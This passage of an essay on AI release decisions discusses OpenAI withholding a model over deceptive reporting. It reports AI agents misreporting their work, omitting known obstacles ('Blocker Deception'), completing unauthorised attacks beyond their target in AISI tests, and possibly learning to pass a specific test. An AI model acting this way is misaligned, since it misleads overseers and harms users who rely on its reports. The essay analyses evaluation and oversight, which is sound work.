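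OpenAI seems to have applied a hurdle. GPT-6.1 Astra resembled Agent A in the earlier example, in that it was better at finishing difficult work and less reliable in reporting on it, and OpenAI didn't let its ability make up for its unreliable reports. But Jain also spoke of a trade-off, and a weighted sum that gave enough weight to scope and honesty would have produced the same refusal. An outsider would need the scores and the decision rule to tell which method OpenAI used.

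OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for how dangerous a model's abilities could be, not for its conduct. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which leads to stronger safeguards. On conduct, OpenAI's safety overview mainly compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the newer model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The overview mentions an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use, but doesn't give the score a model has to reach. The accounts of the GPT-6.1 decision by Rai, Digital Trends and Mint don't give the model's scores or the bar it missed either.

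The choice of test matters as much as the height of the bar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But in AISI's simulated security test, GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks differed, so both results can be right. GPT-6 Astra would have passed a bar based only on OpenAI's test, while one based only on AISI's would have favoured GPT-5.6 Sol.

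### The version that OpenAI did release

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI would look for the cause of the problems, reward better behaviour in training, and use the same base model for later versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. It had paused that training after a September incident involving a different model.

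GPT-6.2 Astra's record on honest reporting is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "Blocker Deception". In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1.

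GPT-6.2 may have slipped less than GPT-6.1 did, the omissions may be less serious than the earlier false reports, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower standard. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. They can rule out the possibility that OpenAI requires a new model to do at least as well as the last on every test of honesty.

Retesting corrected models also makes it more likely that an unsuitable one will pass. If each unsuitable version has a 20% chance of passing by luck, a developer who tests three has a 49% chance of passing at least one. Training a model on the behaviour it failed can also teach it to pass that particular test. A developer can reduce both risks by keeping some tests out of training and requiring a stronger result after each failure. The retailer should do the same if a vendor says it has fixed an agent that the retailer rejected.

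### Who should decide when the developer profits

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its work on new models over safety concerns, while Anthropic maintained that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Each may have been right about its own models, but both had a lot of money at stake in the decision.

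This affects decisions under the expected-loss rule even if everyone is honest. Suppose a company receives the whole benefit of removing a check but bears only a tenth of the cost of a failure, while customers and strangers bear the rest. For a $500 failure, it would enter $50 as *C*, get an expected loss of $0.60, and remove the check. A company that can recover nine payments in ten would get the same answer, but here nobody recovers the money.

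Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that no private company should make such decisions. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic because of the delay, and a competitor under the same pressure might choose differently. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

Some incentives discourage release. Jackson himself notes signs that investors were reacting badly to safety concerns, and an agent that misreports its work will eventually lose customers. OpenAI gave up a launch it had planned for October. But we can't tell from one costly refusal how many other models should have failed and didn't, because the company publishes neither its pass marks nor most of its close calls.

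Taking the decision away from the developer also has drawbacks. The developer's staff know the model best, can examine its internal activity, and can stop a release the same day. An outsider is more independent but usually has less access to the model.

| Who judges | Access | Independence | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house safety team | Full | Weak, since the employer gains from a pass | As much as executives allow |
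| Embedded outside evaluator | Close to that of staff, if the developer agrees | Depends on who pays and who may publish | Usually only advice |
| Auditor | Records, procedures and some tests, by contract | Weaker if the developer chooses and pays | Usually none, but can refuse to sign |
| Outside tester of released products | The same as any customer | Strong if nobody under test pays | None before release |
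| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Strong towards the developer, less so towards politicians | Can restrict or fine, if the law allows |

An *embedded evaluator* works for an outside organisation but sits inside the developer and sees roughly what its staff see. In September 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and stronger safety measures, and both companies promised to admit embedded evaluators. This arrangement offers the best combination of access and independence, but it depends on the developer's goodwill. If the developer can end the contract or edit the report, the evaluator is little more independent than a member of staff.

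Outside testers already have some access before release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card lists alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research. AISI could also test the model with its cyber classifiers switched off, which ordinary customers could not do. AISI published findings on the simulated attacks that were embarrassing for OpenAI, which is good evidence of its independence. But it published them on 28 September, 25 days after the release began, and it had no power to delay the release.

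A tester that works only with released products needs nobody's permission, but it still needs funding. Gray Swan, whose ranking put GPT-6.2 Astra first for not exploiting flawed scoring, says that it funds its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. UA.News reports that it has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's own models were among the worst performers in the ranking, so there is no sign that the connection helped them. A buyer should still want to know about it, just as it helps to know that a publisher of integrity tests paid for a study of them.

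The same problem is worse for auditors chosen by the company they audit. Assigning auditors at random through a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would reduce it, but developers that dislike the arrangement can stay out as long as audits are voluntary.

Only a regulator can insist that AI companies meet a bar. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that in August 2026 the European Union gained powers to inspect AI models due for release there, restrict their access to its market and fine the companies that provide them. According to the article, the United States had no equivalent, and a White House framework was still in development. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was promoting a bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. The bill would help after a bad decision but wouldn't change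 who makes the decision. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

A regulator with the legal power to demand a model but without the expertise to test it will depend on the developer's results, and one that has to approve every update could delay security fixes. A sensible division would leave most of the testing to the developer, let outsiders write some of the tests and withhold them from the developer, and give a public body the power to enforce a pass mark published in advance. Publishing the pass mark before testing is the easiest of these steps. OpenAI could do it for its next model without waiting for a law, and outsiders could then see whether the pass mark had changed.

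The retailer has its own conflict of interest. It saves $1 on every refund that no clerk checks, but when the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer may give up, and the loss then never appears in the retailer's accounts. The manager whose budget pays for the clerks is therefore the wrong person to set the pass mark. Someone responsible for customer complaints could set it instead, before the trial starts, and count each valid claim the agent refuses as a loss, even if the customer never complains.
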